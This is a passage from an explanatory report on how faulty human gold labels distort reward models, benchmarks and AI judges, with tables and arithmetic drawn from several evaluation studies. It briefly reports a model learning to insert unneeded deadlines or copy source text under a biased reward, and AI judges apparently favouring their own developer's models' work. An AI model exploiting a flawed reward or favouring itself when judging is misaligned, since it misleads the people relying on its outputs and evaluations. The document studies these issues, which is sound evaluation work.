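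Finally, a developer is entitled to set its own rules. If summaries must include deadlines, a labeler who says "60%" for the dog post hasn't learned the rule. The researchers' earlier votes are still useful because they showed that the rule was missing. Once the team has written it, the researchers can record which summary the guidelines favor in each new comparison and which one they would choose themselves. If they agree on what the guidelines favor but split on their own choices, the rule is clear and the gold label can stand, even though some of them would have preferred a different rule.

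## What faulty gold labels do to reward models, benchmarks and AI judges

Faulty gold labels do most of their damage when a team uses them to train labelers, rank models or check an AI judge. How much damage they do depends largely on whether the errors are random or all in the same direction.

### Random errors and shared errors

If many people vote on a pair of summaries and each picks the better one 84% of the time, a reward model trained on their votes learns to predict an 84% preference. It then scores the better summary ln(0.84/0.16) = 1.66 higher than the other. If the voters had been right 95% of the time, the gap would have been 2.94 (own arithmetic). Random errors narrow the gap, but the better summary still scores higher.

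Suppose the researchers overrate deadlines and have trained their labelers to do the same. On the pairs where this bias misleads them, 84% of labelers vote for the worse summary, so the reward model scores it 1.66 higher. Collecting more votes only reinforces the reward model's error. Because deadlines score well, the language model then learns to put them into summaries where nobody needs them. Something similar may have happened in 2019, when labelers favored copied text and the trained model copied most of its sentences.

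Wrong gold labels also distort benchmarks. Suppose model X writes a better summary than model Y in 60% of comparisons. If 16% of the labels are wrong at random, X appears to win only about 57%, so its lead shrinks from 20 points to 14 and takes about twice as many comparisons to detect. If only 10% of the labels are wrong but every error favors Y, the two models appear tied (own arithmetic).

### Training on easy and disputed comparisons

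If random errors mostly average out, a team needn't throw away every comparison that people disagree about. Gooding and Mansoor tested this with the 2020 project's data. They trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a set with a spread of agreement levels similar to the full dataset's, and a random sample.

They then had each reward model score summaries of news articles and compared its ranking with experts' ratings of four qualities. The table gives Kendall's tau for each, a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The averages are this report's own calculations.

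| Training comparisons | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Training a reward model only on disputed comparisons worked badly, as we would expect if many of those labels are nearly random. Training only on undisputed comparisons gave good results for consistency (whether a summary matches the facts in the article) but weaker results for coherence and relevance. Gooding and Mansoor suspect that when everyone agrees, the two summaries often differ in some obvious way, so the reward model learns superficial signs of quality.

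Gooding and Mansoor favor the spread because it produced the most accurate reward model on 1,267 held-out comparisons, and a small summarizer trained with that reward model scored highest on word overlap with reference summaries. Yet the random sample has the best average correlation in the table. They acknowledge that the random sample had much the same mix of agreement as the spread, and they give no margins of error for the correlations. The evidence is good enough to advise against training only on disputed comparisons and gives some reason to keep a mix, but it doesn't show that deliberately balancing the mix works better than drawing at random. The 2020 project also found no benefit from dropping the labelers who agreed least with researchers.

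### When two groups label the same items

A gold set can also be faulty because of who supplied the labels. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by one independent researcher, measured how much labels change when a different group provides them. In MT-Bench, the benchmark's own authors and recruited experts had judged some of the same items, which allows a rare test of researchers' labels against outsiders'. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged every pair of responses.

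Annotators could choose a tie, and the two experts in MultiPref gave different answers on 50.1% of items. Jha limits the main analysis to items on which each group was unanimous, to avoid having to break such splits.

| Dataset | Groups compared | Items | Different label | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Benchmark authors and recruited experts | 246 | 30.5% | 8.5% |
| MultiPref | Experts and crowdworkers | 2,885 | 23.6% | 9.2% |

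In most of the disagreements, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner. The two groups picked opposite winners less often, on about 21 items in MT-Bench and 265 in MultiPref (own arithmetic).

Chance disagreement among individuals could account for all these reversals, even if the groups share one standard. Two pairs of people with the same standard can each agree on an item and still name opposite winners. If everyone errs independently and is right 84% of the time, this will happen on about 7% of the items on which each pair agrees. If 46% of comparisons are clear and the rest are coin flips, the figure is about 11% (own arithmetic). Both observed rates fall between these two values. Jha doesn't report such a baseline for MultiPref, but one could be estimated by regrouping each item's four annotators into two mixed pairs, each with one expert and one crowdworker, and counting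 the reversals again.

The tie-breaking rule matters even more than the choice of group. Jha tried several rules on all 10,461 comparisons in MultiPref. Under "A over B over tie", for example, a group's label is A if either member chose A.

| Rule for a split group | Different label | Opposite winners | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B over tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| Count every split as a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
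| B over tie over A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| A over tie over B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

Depending on the rule, the groups reverse each other on 2.5% to 29.8% of comparisons. Jha calls the 9.2% from unanimous items a floor, because those items are easier than the rest. But the 2.5% and 9.2% rates describe the same reversals divided by different totals, since 2.5% of 10,461 and 9.2% of 2,885 are both about 265 (own arithmetic).

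Jha attributes the last rule's effect on the ranking to a quirk of the dataset, in which B wins 1.78 times as often as A. Jha describes that rule as hypothetical and says the main leaderboard uses "A over B over tie". The preprint isn't entirely consistent about which rule was used, because it also reports that labels differed on 48% to 51% of items whether the two models being compared were close in quality or far apart, and those rates fit the last rule better.

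### When a leaderboard changes

Despite these differences, experts' and crowdworkers' labels produced the same ranking of the six models in MultiPref, and the two groups' labels also agreed on the ranking of the six in MT-Bench. Switching groups in MultiPref changed each model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, and most models next to each other on the leaderboard were too far apart for that to change their order.

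Jha also estimated whether the order would survive on a longer leaderboard. Two neighboring models swap places if the shifts in their win rates differ by more than the gap between them. From the six models, Jha estimated that this difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The closest pair, 0.8 points apart, would then have a 38% chance of swapping. If models are evenly spaced over the same range of win rates, the chance that at least one changes place is 28% with six models, 86% with ten and over 99.9% with twenty. Jha trusts the figures for ten and twenty models because resampling the real items also changed the six-model ranking 28% of the time.

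That match is probably a coincidence. Evenly spaced models would be 4 points apart, but four of the five real gaps are smaller than 3 points. If the closest pair alone has a 38% chance of swapping, the chance that at least one pair swaps can't be as low as 28%. Jha's method gives roughly 60% for the real gaps, so it seems to overstate the effect of switching groups. If we shrink the assumed shifts until the method gives 28% for the real leaderboard, the chance of a swap among ten evenly spaced models falls from 86% to about 25%. With twenty models it is still about 98% (own arithmetic). Long leaderboards therefore look vulnerable, but the 86% estimate for ten models isn't very reliable.

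A longer leaderboard did change when physicians corrected its scoring criteria. HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark from OpenAI, scores chatbots' answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians. For *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) had Japanese physicians adapt 79 of its consultations to Japan, where drugs, guidelines and emergency numbers differ. One translated criterion about cough syrup could have penalized a chatbot for an accurate statement about the Japanese product's ingredients.

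Researchers graded 18 models with criteria adapted for Japan and with a plain machine translation. The grader's verdict changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% when it repeated the same grading. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.817, so about 14 of the 153 pairs of models swapped order (own calculation). Some of these swaps may be due to the grader's inconsistency or to the models' new responses to reworded conversations. The translated benchmark would have been good enough to tell strong models from weak ones, but a poor guide to whether a particular answer suited a Japanese patient.

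Jha likewise warns that a stable leaderboard doesn't mean the individual labels are reliable, and conjectures that differences between groups will carry over into reward models. Random differences should partly average out there too, but consistent ones won't.

### Whether human agreement limits a model's accuracy

Researchers often treat the rate at which people agree with each other as the highest accuracy a model could reach. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, which uses 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Three experts, from a pool of 16, judged each pair. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which Lv and colleagues call "a practical upper bound" for models trained on the labels. Their best model picked the preferred report 65.68% of the time, so they conclude that most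 of its remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs.

But 71.4% is how often one expert correctly predicts another's choice, and the predicting expert's own choice is noisy. A model that always picked the report most experts would prefer would avoid that noise. The reasoning that gave a best possible score of 73% to 84% against one of the 2020 researchers applies here. Chance-corrected agreement is 2 × 0.714 − 1 = 0.428, and its square root is 0.654. The best predictor of a single expert's choice would be right between (1 + 0.428)/2 = 71% and (1 + 0.654)/2 = 83% of the time (own arithmetic). The lower figure assumes that experts all agree on some comparisons and choose at random on the rest, while the higher one assumes that they make independent errors.

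Lv and colleagues also scored their model against the majority of at least three experts, which is easier to predict than one person's choice. With three votes, the best possible score is still 71% if the disputes are coin flips, but it rises to 92% if the errors are independent (own arithmetic). The model's score is therefore between 37% and 73% of the way from guessing to the best possible score. We can't tell from the agreement rate whether most of its remaining errors are avoidable.

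Anthropic's largest reward model in 2022 passed this supposed limit by agreeing with the company's researchers slightly more than its crowdworkers did.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) also describes human disagreement as a structural ceiling. It analyzed 60,896 physician judgments of whether a chatbot's response met a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Differences between criteria explained 15.8% of the variation in the labels and differences between physicians explained 2.4%, leaving 81.8% unexplained.

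The unexplained 81.8% includes every real difference in quality between responses, even those on which all the physicians agreed, because the statistical model had no term for the individual response. It is therefore not a measure of disagreement. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high for prompts that lacked context or were ambiguously worded as for prompts with no uncertainty. Real medical ambiguity made no difference to the odds (a ratio of 1.01). Fixing the prompts might therefore raise physicians' agreement, and with it any limit on a model's score, but probably not by much, since missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation.

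### Checking an AI judge against experts

Developers want AI judges because expert grading is slow. In *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks such as legal and nursing work, an expert took 109 minutes on average to assess one piece of a model's work. To check whether an AI judge can replace the experts, a team has both grade the same sample and counts how often their grades match.

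*GDPval*'s automated judge decides whether a model's work is better than a professional's. If a tie called by only one side counts as half an agreement, the judge agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, which is close to the 70.8% rate at which two experts agreed with each other. If experts had agreed 95% of the time, the same 65.7% would mean that the judge was often wrong on comparisons that experts found easy.

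If we ignore ties and assume independent errors, the 5-point difference corresponds to a gap in accuracy of about 8 points, with experts right 82% of the time and the judge 74% (own arithmetic).

Agreement also varies around the average depending on which model's work the judge grades. *GDPval*'s judge, which is based on GPT-5, agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models, perhaps because models tend to favor their own answers. Agreement was highest on work by weak models, partly because those comparisons are predictable. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work to the professional's only 12.5% of the time, so a judge that always chose the professional could agree with experts up to 87.5% of the time without reading either piece of work (own arithmetic). OpenAI doesn't consider the judge a full substitute for experts.

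HealthBench has the same problem with lopsided answers, because physicians marked 77% of criteria as met. Its developers therefore used a measure called macro F1. For the "met" labels, F1 is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of criteria that judge and physician both marked as met, FP the number that only the judge did, and FN the number that only the physician did. Macro F1 averages this with the same calculation for "not met". A judge that marked everything as met would be right 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only 0.44 (own arithmetic). GPT-4.1, HealthBench's grader, scored 0.709. Borgohain and Mariathas report that agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, and so did agreement between the model and physicians, so GPT-4.1 matched a physician about as well as another physician would.

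Newer medical benchmarks routinely measure how often human graders agree. For *LiveMedBench* (2026), two physicians and the AI judge graded 50 random cases, and the developers used the physicians' agreement with each other as the baseline. With only 50 cases, an agreement rate of 75% would have a margin of error of about ±12 points (own arithmetic).

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) checked its AI judge on 159 items against three senior physicians who hadn't helped to write the criteria. Each physician was scored against the other two, with a fourth settling their disagreements, which resembles holding out a researcher to set a pass mark. The judge passed if its macro F1 was no lower than the physicians' lower quartile, or if its 95% range included their mean. The second condition is too generous because a smaller sample gives a wider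 range, so a mediocre judge could pass because the team had collected too little data. Calderon and colleagues' test for replacing annotators instead requires the candidate to show that it is good enough. All the responses in the check came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and *GDPval*'s results suggest that a judge may do worse on another model's responses.

Adjudicated gold labels make it harder to choose a fair human baseline. For *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians independently graded the same responses and agreed on 75.6% of 911 shared items. A group that included physicians then settled the disagreements to make a gold set for checking the AI judge. If the group always sided with one of the two physicians, they would match the final labels on an average of 88% of items, because each disputed label would match one of them (own arithmetic). That figure is inflated because their own grades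 helped determine the gold labels, as when a researcher is scored against a majority that includes her own vote. An AI judge should therefore be compared with a physician who wasn't involved in making the labels.

A judge's score also depends on which people supplied the gold labels. Jha had three open-weight models each judge 2,500 comparisons from MultiPref, showing them every pair in both orders. The table covers the comparisons on which a judge gave the same answer both times.

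| AI judge | Agrees with experts | Agrees with crowdworkers | Difference (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points (3.4 to 10.3) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points (2.2 to 8.2) |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points (0.8 to 6.7) |

All three judges agreed more with the crowd. When Jha included the items on which the judges contradicted themselves, the differences fell to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and the range for two of the judges reached zero. An earlier run of the second judge on half as many items was also inconclusive.

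The cause is unclear. The judges may have learned crowdworkers' preferences, since developers often buy preference data from crowdworkers, but Jha couldn't find out what these models were trained on. Crowdworkers' labels might also be less noisy and so easier to match. Jha proposed this second explanation but later withdrew it because, if it were right, more consistent judges should have leaned further toward the crowdworkers, and they leaned less. That trend is weak evidence because it comes from only three judges.

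The judges' inconsistency was a bigger problem than their leaning. Swapping the order of the responses reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of items. When Jha changed only the required answer format, one judge gave the same verdict just 47.2% of the time. A team that tests its judge in one order and one format may mistake these effects for disagreement with its experts.

### When more than one answer is acceptable

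These checks all assume that each item has one right answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how a team can choose the wrong judge when that isn't true.

Suppose people read 100 forum replies and think that "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable answers for 40 of them. If they have to choose, they label those 40 "not toxic". Judge X rates the same answers as reasonable for every reply, but picks "toxic" for those 40 when it has to choose. Judge Y rates only "not toxic" as reasonable for those 40. On forced choices, X agrees with people on 60 replies and Y on all 100, so a team that wants the judge with the higher agreement picks Y. But if the team wants to hide every reply that people could reasonably call toxic, it should have picked X and asked it for all the reasonable answers.

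Guerdan and colleagues tested eight language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, such as deciding whether a text was fluent or factually consistent. They asked the models both for a single answer and for every answer they considered reasonable. The models handled doubtful cases very differently. On the fluency task, the chance that a model that had answered "no" would also accept "yes" ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked best on this task under a common method of comparing judges' answers with people's, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how much of the text was fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

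The human ratings in the experiment were partly simulated, because the datasets recorded only people's forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often people would have accepted another answer, and they tried a range of rates. The best forced-choice measure, which compares the whole distribution of answers, did nearly as well as their own measure until that rate reached about 20% to 30%. We don't know how often real raters exceed that level.

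Their first recommendation is to remove the ambiguity, for example by adding a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option. If that isn't possible, raters should mark every answer they find reasonable. A team that already has a forced-choice gold set needn't start again, because in the simulations, collecting both kinds of answer on 100 items was enough to choose judges almost as well as having both for the whole set. For the dog post, each researcher would say which summary she prefers and whether she would accept the other one, and an AI judge would answer the same two questions.
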